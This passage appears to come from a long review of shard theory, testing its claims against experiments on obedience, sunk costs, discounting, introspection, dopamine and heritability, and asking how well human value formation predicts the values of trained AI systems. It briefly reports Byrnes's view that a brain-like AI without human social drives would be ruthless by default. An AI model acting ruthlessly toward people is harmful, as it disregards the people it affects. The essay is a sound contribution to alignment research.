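Most of the table fits Pope and Turner's explanation, in which the experimenter activates obedience-shards and cooperation-shards that people acquired around parents and teachers. People obey less when the experimenter leaves the room and when the learner is closer. But Milgram changed these features because he already suspected that they mattered, and he had his own explanation, that people in a hierarchy come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Pope and Turner say that they could not have predicted the obedience rate in advance. The effect of the learner's protests fits their explanation slightly less well. If signs of suffering activate an influence against causing harm, the protests should have clearly reduced obedience,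 but the number who obeyed fell only from 26 of 40 people to 25.

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's volunteers. Among people who first watched someone else refuse, the figure was 63 per cent, which was not a significant drop. This makes the effect of other people's example less certain, but it doesn't overturn Milgram's 10 per cent, because Burger used one refuser where Milgram had used two and ended his experiment much earlier. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's own records in 2020 and found that people who believed the learner was in real pain were less likely to obey. Some of the differences in the table could therefore reflect how convincing each set-up was.

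Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Megan Birney tested a rival explanation in 2014, using a milder task. They found that appeals to the study's scientific value kept people going better than direct orders. This suggests that Milgram's volunteers were cooperating with a project they believed in. The result would count against a theory that mentioned only obedience-shards, since people learn obedience from parents and teachers who give direct orders. Pope and Turner's explanation also includes cooperation-shards, so it fits either result.

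### Sunk costs in people and pigeons

People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. *The Role of Discriminative Stimuli in the Sunk Cost Effect* (Navarro and Fantino, 2007) lists the three explanations that researchers discuss most: people may want to justify their earlier decision, take risks to avoid accepting a loss, or dislike waste. It also describes research on past reinforcement, which is closer to shard theory. People whom experimenters had earlier rewarded only some of the time put more imaginary money into a losing venture than people rewarded every time.

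Pope and Turner also suggest that the shards that favoured a plan stay active and keep supporting it while someone pursues it. They further suggest that the benefits of the present activity activate shards more strongly than the imagined benefits of an alternative, because they are concrete.

They acknowledge an experiment that seems to contradict them, the fourth in Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe's *Sunk Cost*. It used eight pigeons in two groups of four. A green key normally required 30 pecks for food and a red key always required 10. After a bird had pecked the green key 0, 10, 15 or 20 times, it could go back to green or switch to red. For the first group, earlier pecks counted towards the 30. For the second group, the number still required on green was randomly set to 10, 15, 20 or 30, regardless of earlier pecks.

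The first group showed a strong sunk-cost effect. After 10 pecks, they went back to green 76.5 per cent of the time, although green needed 20 more pecks and red only 10. With four birds, this figure was not statistically significant, but the 87.8 per cent return rate after 15 pecks was. All the birds in the second group strongly preferred red, however many pecks they had already made.

The amount of work remaining can't explain the difference. If the four random amounts were equally likely, the second group faced an average of 18.75 more pecks on green, slightly fewer than the 20 the first group accepted after 10 pecks. Both groups had also just been pecking green, so if active shards simply support whatever the animal is doing, the second group should have shown some tendency to stay. The groups differed in that pecking green had reliably brought the first group closer to food.

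A shard theorist can therefore say that the two groups had different reinforcement histories and so acquired different shards. This is reasonable, but it abandons the original explanation, which attributed the result to the plan being active at the time. Pope and Turner acknowledged that they might have analysed the experiment wrongly, and said that probably no theory neatly explains every result in the large literature on biases.

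Other pigeon experiments also suggest that history matters. The birds in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* did not commit the fallacy before they had relevant experience with the keys, but some did after particular kinds of training. In *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons* (Macaskill and Hackenberg, 2012), pigeons that had persisted under one schedule of rewards were then trained under conditions that strongly favoured giving up. When they returned to the first schedule, they consistently gave up there too. These results make it hard to attribute the effect entirely to human culture. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* makes the same point about the idea that people persist because they have learned not to waste things.

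Signals also affect whether animals and people persist. In a 2005 experiment that Navarro and Fantino describe, pigeons got food after 10 pecks on half the trials and after 40, 80 or 160 on the others. A pigeon could peck a second key at any time to start a new trial. After 10 pecks without food, the average number still needed rose from 45 to 70, so the best policy was to quit. When the key turned red at that point, all four birds quit every time in the sessions with surviving data. When the colour never changed, three of the four persisted almost every time. Students playing a similar game for imaginary money persisted on 35 per cent of the relevant trials with colour changes and 57 per cent without them.

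Macaskill and Hackenberg found that signals sometimes made pigeons quit even when persisting would have taken fewer pecks. The simplest interpretation, that animals persist when they can't tell that their prospects have worsened, doesn't explain this, because a bird that used the signal only to work out the best option would have persisted. The finding is some evidence that a cue can trigger a learned response even when another response would be better, as one would expect from shard theory. Macaskill and Hackenberg offer other explanations, such as impulsiveness or a wish to get away from a light associated with hard work.

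Bownds (2018), in *When persistence doesn't pay*, reports experiments in which mice, rats and people were sensitive to the time they had spent after making an initial decision, but not to the time they had spent deliberating. Pope and Turner would also need to explain why a shard affects behaviour in this way only after the animal has made that decision.

### Money now or later

Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365. This is inconsistent for anyone who discounts the future at a constant rate. If each day's delay multiplies the value of money by δ, such a person prefers the $500 on day t when

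500 · δᵗ > 505 · δᵗ⁺¹, that is, when δ < 500/505 ≈ 0.990

The date t cancels out, so the choice should be the same today and in a year. Psychologists and economists had long explained the reversal by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of an amount A after a delay of D days is A/(1 + kD). With k = 0.02, $505 tomorrow is worth about $495 now, so the person takes the $500 today. When both sums are a year further away, the $500 is worth about $60.24 and the $505 about $60.70, so the person waits the extra day for the $505.

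Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards, so people might look like hyperbolic discounters without their brains representing any discount rate. That would be a real addition, but Pope and Turner say they have no satisfying account of why the two contexts activate different shards. Without one, they have only restated the preference reversal in terms of shards.

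Readers proposed ways to fill the gap. One suggested that life is better on payday, which strengthens a liking for being paid today. Another pointed out that a cake on the table is more certain than a promised cake, so immediate offers have led to rewards more reliably. That reader predicted that people who grew up around dependable adults would be more willing to wait. In a related 2013 study, Celeste Kidd and colleagues had an adult either keep or break a promise to bring children better art supplies. The children then waited about twelve minutes for a second marshmallow if the adult had kept the promise, and about three minutes if not. But a child who simply judged whether the adult would return would behave the same way.

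The example has also become less secure. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found in 2015 that people showed little bias towards the present when choosing between payments, but a clear bias when deciding when to do tedious work. A shard theorist could count this difference as support, but economists can also explain it by noting that people can save or borrow money, so they need not enjoy a payment on the day it arrives.

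Pope and Turner's example of a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle is better evidence for shard theory. Someone with one fixed set of preferences would have no reason to avoid merely seeing the sweets, but avoiding the aisle makes sense if seeing sweets strengthens the desire for them. This counts only against the simplest single-goal account, because a hyperbolic discounter who foresees giving in has the same reason to stay away.

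### Would shard theory have ruled out the sunflowers?

Pope and Turner anticipated the objection that shard theory can explain anything. They made up a false claim and tried to explain it with the theory. The claim was that people reliably become more timid among tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. People may have pleasant associations with sunflowers, but Pope and Turner could think of no past reward that would have strengthened timidity around the flowers. They concluded that people have no shard that makes them timid there, and that shard theory therefore does not explain everything.

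They knew the claim was false before they looked for an explanation, so this was a poor test. One reader quickly supplied a history that might have produced the effect. Places with sunflowers resemble other pleasant, calm places that are not school or work, so people might have learned to be less guarded there. When a defender asked how this would create a sunflower-timidity shard, the reader suggested a broader shard for timidity in nature, which sunflowers symbolize. It is just as easy to invent a story in which small children spend years surrounded by much taller adults and get rewards for doing what those adults ask. If a psychologist had reported that sunflowers make people timid, a shard theorist could have offered either story.

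Shard theory would rule out an effect only if no past reinforcement could have produced it, and failing to think of a suitable history is weak evidence of that. Proponents don't always treat such a failure as decisive. When a reader asked how romantic jealousy could grow out of simple reward circuits, the reply began "I don't know" and suggested imitation, culture and bad experiences of being left alone. The defender did not doubt that jealousy exists, whereas Pope and Turner took the lack of an explanation as a reason to reject the sunflower effect. The cases were treated differently because everyone already knew that jealousy was real and the sunflower effect was not.

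An experimenter could test the sunflower example by controlling which behaviour volunteers are rewarded for. One group could play a game that rewards them for giving way to others in a field of sunflowers and for standing firm in a city street. A second group would get the opposite rewards. Shard theory predicts that each group will later give way more in the setting where giving way was rewarded, even after the rewards stop. Finding that the groups behaved alike in both settings would count against the theory. Ordinary conditioning theory makes the same prediction, so a positive result would support only the idea that the two theories share.

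### What introspection can show

Critics have good reason to distrust introspection as evidence about the causes of behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often rely on common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, much as an outside observer would.

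In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. In 2012 Hall and colleagues reversed the meaning of moral statements that people had just rated in a survey. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many then argued for the opposite of their original view. The second study is especially relevant to shard theory because it concerns moral values, which people say they care about most.

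Some self-reports are still useful despite these experiments. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can reliably say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, as long as nobody asks them to explain their thoughts. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with an interviewer who guided people back through the moment of choice before asking for reasons. Those participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with about a third without the interview. So people can report some of what happened, especially soon afterwards and with careful questioning, but they are much less reliable about why it happened.

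Shard theory needs reports of what people feel and of what produces those feelings. Someone can credibly say that the sight of a cake made them want it, or that they felt torn between staying in and going out. But nobody can observe by introspection that past rewards built the wish for cake, or that the wish is a separate computation rather than one output of a single system weighing everything. A hyperbolic discounter or a person with one complicated goal could have the same feelings. Introspection can therefore suggest the theory and give examples of changing desires, but it can't support the claims about reinforcement and structure that distinguish shard theory from its rivals.

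People also disagree about what introspection shows. Chan wrote that shard theory doesn't map well onto his inner experience. A commenter replied that their experience had led them to something like it, but that much of the theory seemed so obvious that this might be clouding their judgement. Chan then explained that he could easily divide his behaviour into learned habits of thought, but did not recognise separate parts that each care about something different, such as juice or sweets. Those parts are what make shard theory a theory of values. The commenter's version put less emphasis on values and more on patterns of thinking, so the two views were closer than they first appeared.

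Another reader pointed to therapies in which people talk to "parts" of themselves, which often seem to have their own beliefs about the world. A defender of shard theory guessed that even advanced shards have no private world models. That guess implies that some vivid introspective reports are misleading, so the defender needs evidence from outside introspection to decide which ones to trust.

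## Evidence from brains and genes, and whether it carries over to AI

Neuroscience can test parts of shard theory without relying on self-reports. It bears most directly on the three assumptions behind the theory's account of human values. Two of them, reinforcement learning and self-supervised prediction, have good support, but many rival accounts share them. The third, learning from scratch, is more disputed.

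### Dopamine, reward and prediction

Some neurons deep in the brain release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between other neurons change. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire. After the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this pattern matches a quantity used in reinforcement learning, the reward prediction error:

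δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later reward. If a monkey expects 0.8 units of juice and gets 1, with nothing more to come, the error is +0.2. If it gets none, the error is −0.8. A fully expected reward produces no error, so the animal learns nothing new from it.

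Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed in 2013 that the dopamine signal can cause learning. A rat normally learns little about a new cue if another cue already predicts a sugar reward. When the researchers switched on the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the new cue.

Reward strengthens recent activity over a shorter window than the thirty seconds Udell guessed. Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that dopamine enlarged recently active connections in slices of mouse brain only if it arrived within about two seconds. To learn from rewards that come later, the brain needs something to bridge the delay. The estimate V can do this, because the sight of a juice pouch comes to produce a dopamine signal before any juice arrives.

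Later experiments have complicated the picture:

- Ben Engelhard and colleagues (2019) found that individual dopamine neurons in mice also responded to the animal's position, its speed and other features of the task.
- Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) could explain their recordings better with a rule in which the animal looks back from a reward to find what reliably came before it.
- Luke Coddington and colleagues (2023) found that dopamine in one region seemed to set how fast mice learned, rather than to carry the error itself.
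- Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal at the rear of the striatum, a structure involved in choosing actions, that tracked how unexpected an action was, whether or not it led to reward. The signal strengthened whatever the mouse usually did in that situation.

The last result fits shard theory in that it describes influences that particular situations trigger. But repetition builds these influences, whereas shard theory says that reward does.

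This evidence casts little doubt on the claim that reward changes the brain, but it doesn't favour shards over other accounts of what those changes produce. The V in the equation is a single learned estimate of future reward, the value function that Roger thought shard theory was trying to replace. A single estimate looks too simple if different groups of dopamine neurons drive different kinds of learning, but several specialised learning systems would not necessarily be separate shards for things like juice and friendship.

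There is also good evidence that the brain predicts sensory input. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor and sometimes froze the scene while the mice were still running. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch. Such findings support the claim that prediction helps to build a world model, but they don't show which parts of that model a person will come to value.

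### How much of the cortex starts out random

Steven Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, learns from scratch and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reflexes and supplies the signals that guide learning.

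He gives four reasons for this view in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*: general considerations about how brains work, data from newborns, the similarity of different patches of cortex, and the way some circuits seem to scramble their inputs. If a circuit mixes its inputs at random, genes can't set the downstream connections in advance, because they can't contain information about what each input will mean. Byrnes says he isn't sure whether neuroscientists in general would accept the view.

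Some experiments support it. Mriganka Sur's group rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does, and the ferrets reacted to the signals as light. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported on monkeys raised by humans in masks so that they never saw a face. The monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex that respond specially to faces, though they did develop patches for hands, which they had seen. Recent atlases of brain cells also fit Byrnes's division. The hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex repeats similar modules many times, as one might expect if genes build specific machinery in the hypothalamus and brainstem and a general learning system in the cortex.

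Other results are harder to reconcile with it. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues found in 2022 that the cortex of infants between two and nine months old already responds selectively to faces. Infants that age have had time to see many faces, but Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found in 2020 that people blind from birth use the same region when they explore faces by touch. Yoichi Sugita's monkeys also grew up without seeing faces, but unlike Arcaro's, they preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects from the start. And when rat pups first leave the nest, the cells that signal which way the head is pointing already work almost as they do in adults.

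Byrnes's version of the assumption is consistent with some of this evidence. He accepts that genes set the large-scale wiring of the cortex and the differences between its regions, which prepares each region to learn certain kinds of pattern. He compares this to an image-recognition network before training. Its designers have decided which layers connect and how it treats neighbouring pixels, but the weights are random and the network can't recognise anything yet. On this view, the face region in blind people could develop where it does because of what that part of the cortex connects to.

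This makes the assumption more plausible and less informative. Finding an adult's face region in a predictable place no longer counts against it, but finding a detailed circuit in the cortex that does something specific before any relevant experience would. A commenter suggested to Byrnes that genes might preset a few weights in an otherwise untrained circuit, so that an animal could flinch correctly from the start and improve with practice. In a reply under *The short-term predictor*, Byrnes said he doubted that any part of the brain works this way, but that if one did, learning from scratch would be wrong and the larger picture would change little.

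Both sides of this dispute accept that animals have inborn responses. In 2013 Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed mice a dark disc expanding overhead, like a diving bird, and most of the mice froze or fled the first time they saw it. The circuits for this response run largely through the midbrain, which is consistent with a Steering Subsystem. The two sides disagree about how many such circuits there are and how much of human values they explain.

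### Why genes can't easily point to a learned concept

If people learn their concepts, genes can't hard-wire a liking for a particular concept or a fear of it. Pope and Turner's main example is the fear of death. Genes would have to build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear, but they couldn't specify which neurons it should monitor. Researchers face a similar problem when they look for the concept of a tree inside a trained network. Pope and Turner conclude that genes can't hard-code many human values and biases.

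Byrnes agrees with the central step. He finds it implausible that the same few temporal-lobe neurons stand for death in everyone and that genes wire those neurons to fear, because small children have no concept of death and some cultures might have two. But he thinks genes could still produce a specific fear by a less direct route that involves learning. He also objects to calling the reward circuitry "crude". He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes.

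Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejected the argument in October 2022. He wrote that evolution never has to put information about a finished organ back into the genome, because genes that happen to build a better spine spread. If the argument were sound, he said, spines, hearts and retinas could not have evolved either. Pope replied that he was describing a limit on the mechanisms available to genes, not denying that evolution works. Pope's position is stronger, because a growing spine follows chemical signals that occur in the same places in every embryo, whereas a learned concept has no fixed place.

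Pope also argued that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes. Storing a single bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 17,000 times as much. But as someone objected in the discussion, a short program can generate far more data than it contains. And specifying a circuit of 10,000 connections, at 50 bits each, would use less than 0.01 per cent of the genome's capacity. The size limit shows that most of the brain's detail comes from somewhere other than a genetic blueprint, but it leaves room for thousands of inborn circuits.

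The indirect routes can also be quite precise. A newly hatched chick is innately attracted to things shaped like a head and neck, and it learns the appearance of whatever it then follows. Together, these tendencies usually attach the chick to its mother, although no gene encodes her appearance. The salt-starved rats are a similar case. On AXRP, Pope suggested that genes might locate anger in a similarly indirect way. If people tend to be angry both when hungry and when in pain, a circuit that finds what the two states have in common will identify anger better than hunger or pain would alone.

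Such proposals answer the charge that shard theory ignores biology, but they weaken the contrast Pope and Turner wanted to draw between shard theory and the idea that genes build a large, complicated set of drives. The inaccessibility argument rules out wiring those drives directly to learned concepts, but it doesn't show how many indirect ways evolution found to build them. If there are hundreds, human values may owe as much to evolved design as Miller believes, even though each of those ways works through learning.

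### Miller's evidence from heritability

Miller's main objection was empirical. He called shard theory a relatively "blank slate" view and said that behaviour genetics had already refuted it. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, the simplest formulas give

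heritability = 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50

shared family environment = 2 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0

The remaining half comes from experiences that the twins don't share, and from errors of measurement.

Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues that covered 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and family environment usually had little effect. He also listed heritability estimates for values and closely related traits.

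| Trait | Heritability in Miller's summary |
|---|---|
| Political values | about 40% |
| The five main personality traits | about 40% |
| Obesity, which he took to reflect sensitivity to food reward | about 45% |
| Intelligence in infancy | about 20% |
| Intelligence in adulthood | about 80% |
| Behaviour in animals, averaged over 476 estimates | 24% |

He also reported genetic influence on moral intuitions, religiosity, jealousy and food preferences. If genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience shaped everything else, he argued, heritability should fall with age, but for intelligence it rises. Some heritable traits, such as voting habits and parenting styles, don't appear until adulthood. He added that brain-imaging studies find genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, not only in the regions beneath it.

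Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a blank-slate view. He guessed that most traits, including values, are about half genetic. He didn't think the theory strongly predicted any particular level of genetic influence, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism. Turner saw no reason why reward circuits shouldn't differ between people or between the sexes, or change over a lifetime.

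A value can be both highly heritable and entirely learned. For example, suppose children are born with no liking for juice, and every sip adds a fixed amount to their liking. Genes set that amount at 0.8 for half of the children and 1.2 for the other half. Half of each group gets 90 sips and half gets 110.

| | 90 sips | 110 sips |
|---|---|---|
| **0.8 per sip** | 72 | 88 |
| **1.2 per sip** | 108 | 132 |

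The average is 100 and the variance is 504. The two genetic groups average 80 and 120, which gives a variance of 400. So heritability is 400/504, or about 79 per cent, although no child would like juice at all without drinking it. If the children's experiences differ more, with 50 sips for half of them and 150 for the rest, the four scores become 40, 120, 60 and 180, and their variance is 3,000. The genes and the learning rule are the same, but heritability falls to 13 per cent.

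A trait can also be built by genes and have low heritability. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, but most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents, so heritability is low. Similarly, a mental adaptation that everyone shared equally would produce no heritable differences, so high heritability is not direct evidence for the evolved modules Miller favours.

Rising heritability is also less of a problem than he thought. Byrnes imagines a girl whose inborn reward circuits would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who grows up without hearing any. She finds them only as an adult, when she can choose her own company and reading. Pope compared this to an artificial agent that acts randomly at first and increasingly reflects its reward function as it trains. Religiousness seems to follow this pattern. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) estimated its heritability in men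 at 12 per cent for the years when they were growing up and 44 per cent in adulthood, while the influence of the shared home fell.

Miller's evidence on families is harder for shard theory to explain. In most studies of adults, growing up in the same home hardly makes people's values more alike once genes are accounted for. Pope and Turner trace obedience and cooperation to years of reward from parents and teachers, and children raised together share many of those rewards, so one might expect their values to be more alike. Shard theorists could reply that parents may treat siblings differently, and that children with different temperaments seek out different experiences. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they can't detect what the whole culture teaches everyone. Still, the finding suggests that ordinary differences in how parents reward their children have little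 effect on adult values, and Pope and Turner gave no reason to expect that.

The reply about heritability makes shard theory compatible with almost any figure between, say, 10 and 90 per cent, so an average of 49 per cent does not support it. Pope's explanations of particular traits have the same weakness. When Filan asked on AXRP how circuits for sugar and smiles could make religiosity heritable, Pope suggested that genes might set how rewarding a person finds the experience of awe. That may be true, but he would have needed a different explanation only if religiosity had turned out not to be heritable.

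Identical twins could provide a better test. Their genes are nearly the same, so differences between their values should follow differences in what each was rewarded for and in which settings. If one twin spent years in a job that rewarded bluntness and the other in one that rewarded tact, shard theory predicts a lasting difference that is largest in situations resembling work. If large differences in reinforcement had no such effect, that would be strong evidence against the theory, however heritable values are.

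Miller later distinguished two meanings of "blank slate", one about how much genes wire in advance and the other about whether a theory makes any use of the problems that a behaviour evolved to solve. He thought shard theory was blank-slatist mainly in the second sense. Genes can rely on regular features of the world, such as gravity or the presence of parents, for normal development, just as growing lungs rely on air. On this view, a value could be both learned and an adaptation if nearly every childhood supplies the experience it needs. Jealousy might be such a value. Calling it learned would be correct, but would discourage people from asking why it takes the form it does.

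Turner conceded that his mechanistic analysis could hold even if the assumption of learning from scratch were false. But he said that in that case he would start to wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and would rely less on the analysis.

### Attention, imitation and older theories

Even if all three assumptions hold, shard theory may leave out too much of how people learn. This is the main complaint in Rishika Bose's 2024 essay *Shard Theory*, a four-week course project that compares the theory with textbook psychology and neuroscience. Bose accepts that reward shapes what people notice. In a 2016 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues, circles caught people's attention when their colour had earlier earned those people money, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. This fits Pope's suggestion that shards affect which options come to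 mind.

But attention also works from the top down. A separate brain network lets people concentrate on a lecture because they have decided to. Someone on a diet can notice a carton of juice, feel drawn to it and choose water. If they have heard that diets are bad for mental health, they can then reconsider that choice. Bose argues that conscious thought connects experiences from different settings in this way. Shard theorists can say that such thoughts activate a "be healthy" shard, but internal triggers like these are hard to check.

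Imitation is a bigger gap. Bose points out that people copy others from infancy and that most of the concepts behind their long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. A child can come to admire honesty through stories, long before being honest has brought any reward. Pope and Turner could say that earlier rewards for copying admired people made this possible. But then reward explains only why the child copies, and the content of the value comes from the person being copied.

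Bose also doubts that brain structure has little effect on values, since a dog with a person's experiences would still have a dog's values. Bose is probably right about the dog, but dogs differ from people in both their reward circuits and their general brain structure, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. In an overview also called *Shard Theory*, Udell admits that the theory fails some retrodictions about people and that these failures might refute it.

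A reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought that most of the theory's claims were true or nearly true, but that hardly any of the true ones were new. Earlier work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, and on the mind as a group of agents had already covered them. The reviewer thought the new claims were mostly confused, and gave genome inaccessibility and some naive intuitions about reinforcement learning as examples. The reviewer also complained that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

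One reader noticed that shard theory's idea of bidding closely resembles the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a primitive fish. Different regions of its brain send the striatum competing bids to flee, mate or hold on to a rock, and the strongest bid wins. The reader thought the resemblance made shard theory more likely to be right, since Pope and Turner seemed to have reached the idea independently. The resemblance does support the claim that brains choose between competing impulses. But evolution supplied the behaviours that the lamprey's brain regions bid for, so impulses can compete in this way even if reward built none of them.

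If the claims are unoriginal, as the reviewer charges, evidence for them should not count specially in favour of shard theory, but that doesn't make them less true. The reviewer is too hard on genome inaccessibility, which is a real constraint on genes even if Pope and Turner concluded too much from it.

### What the comparison with AI requires

Pope thinks learning within one lifetime is a much closer parallel to training a network than evolution is, and he has estimated that human learning supplies about 60 per cent of the evidence about how AI systems will form values. He was arguing against people who reason from evolution. They argue that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception, so training may likewise produce systems that don't want what their designers rewarded.

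It is closer, but 60 per cent is a lot of weight to give it. Billions of people have formed values, but all with similar brains, similar reward circuits and a human childhood. They provide a lot of evidence about one way of learning but little about what happens when several parts of it change at once. The parallel with a present-day language model depends on at least four similarities.

**A similar learning rule.** Both brains and language models learn by prediction and from reward. In one common method of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to a problem, and the training program subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer scores +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. This resembles a reward prediction error. The score applies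 to every word of the answer, so a pointless remark in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the useful steps, much like the baby's twitch.

Brains and artificial networks are less alike in how they adjust individual connections. Training a network involves calculating how each weight affected the result, and neuroscientists don't know whether the brain has an equivalent. Pope argued on AXRP that this may not matter much. Both systems learn with a lot of random noise, which favours solutions that still work when connections change slightly, and he thinks the data shape what a system finds easy to learn more than its design does. In one experiment he described, researchers trained a network to tell whether points lay inside a circle. Small changes to the trained network's weights tended to alter the radius of the whole circle rather than make an exception for a single point. He expects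 brains to adapt to their data in the same way, but nobody has measured this.

His most direct evidence is that researchers can predict activity in the brain's language areas from activity in a language model reading the same text, in some studies as accurately as the recordings allow. The match improves when the model also predicts words further ahead. However, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed widely used data and found that sentence length, a sentence's position in the passage and the meanings of single words explained most of the match. Even a perfect match would be evidence only about how the two systems represent language, not about what they value.

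A child's reward circuits respond to sugar, pain, warmth and company, whereas a language model's rewards come from programs that check its answers or from other models trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers can therefore reward something as abstract as honesty, to the extent that another model can recognise it. The obstacle that keeps genes from specifying learned concepts is much smaller for developers. This could make AI values easier to shape than human ones, but it also means that AI training lacks the feature of human learning that Pope and Turner used to explain so much.

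Byrnes thinks the difference in rewards is crucial. In essays from late 2025 he proposed that two inborn drives account for much of human decency. One rewards people for thinking that someone they care about is happy. The other rewards them for thinking that people they admire would approve, and it can operate when nobody is watching, which would explain pride and much of conscience. Both drives respond to thoughts about other people's feelings, not just to the sight of a smile. He thinks an AI system that learned as people do but lacked such drives would be ruthless by default.

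In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes presents the design of a suitable reward function as an unsolved problem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* builds on his division of the brain and similarly argues that the part of a learning system that sets its goals matters most, because the system can learn almost anything. If that is right, the human example is reassuring only for systems with human-like rewards. A reader of Pope and Turner's original post had a related worry, that people stay cooperative because they live among equals who respond to what they do. A defender replied that developers have far more control over an AI's rewards than any society has over a person's. That is true, but developers still have to know what to reward.

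Byrnes is arguing about future systems that learn more like brains, not about current language models, which acquire much of their social behaviour by imitating human writing. So for language models, his argument weakens the analogy but doesn't show that they will be ruthless.

**Similar data.** By the age of thirteen a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 150,000 times as many. The child also has a body and acts on the world from the start. Pope replied to this kind of objection by pointing to blind people, whose moral values are much like everyone else's although they lack a major source of data. He made the same point about people who have lived since early childhood with only half a brain. These cases suggest that human values are robust. But blind people have the usual reward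 circuits and grow up among people who hold and talk to them, so the cases don't show that values would survive without those things.

A language model is trained on millions of descriptions of friendship, temptation and guilt by people who already have values. If it then behaves kindly in one setting and selfishly in another, it may be copying the inconsistency of those people. Shard theory would predict the same behaviour, but as a result of the model's own history of reward. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the rewards while keeping the training text the same.

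Pope and Turner expect a baby to value juice and not reward because its rewards begin before it knows that it has a reward circuit. A language model, by contrast, usually gets its first reward after reading much of the internet, including accounts of how developers train language models. By then, the thoughts that reward can strengthen are already sophisticated, and some may be about reward.

Pope suggested on AXRP that the gap was closing. He cited *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a 2023 paper whose method labels text as good or bad while the model is still learning to predict it, and he called this essentially reinforcement learning throughout training. That overstates the similarity, because the model learns what good and bad text look like but isn't rewarded for anything it does. Since then, developers have greatly expanded the reinforcement learning that follows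 pretraining. Language models now learn much more from the results of their own actions, but most of that learning still comes after the model has acquired its picture of the world.

So the parallel between humans and language models is closest for the learning rule, looser for the reward, and poor for the data and the order of learning. Researchers could test how much the order matters by training two copies of a small model on the same text and rewards, with the rewards mixed in from the start for one copy and all at the end for the other. If the copies ended up with similar values in similar contexts, the human case would be a better guide to language models than it now appears. A network that starts from random weights and learns only from reward avoids the problem of order, but it lacks the rich world model that a child builds by prediction.

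## The maze experiment: predictions recorded before the results

In early 2023 Turner led a small team that tested shard theory on a network that had started from random weights and learned only from reward. The network steers a mouse through a maze. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every patch of an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of four directions and to staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps.

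The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time. Turner's team studied what the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

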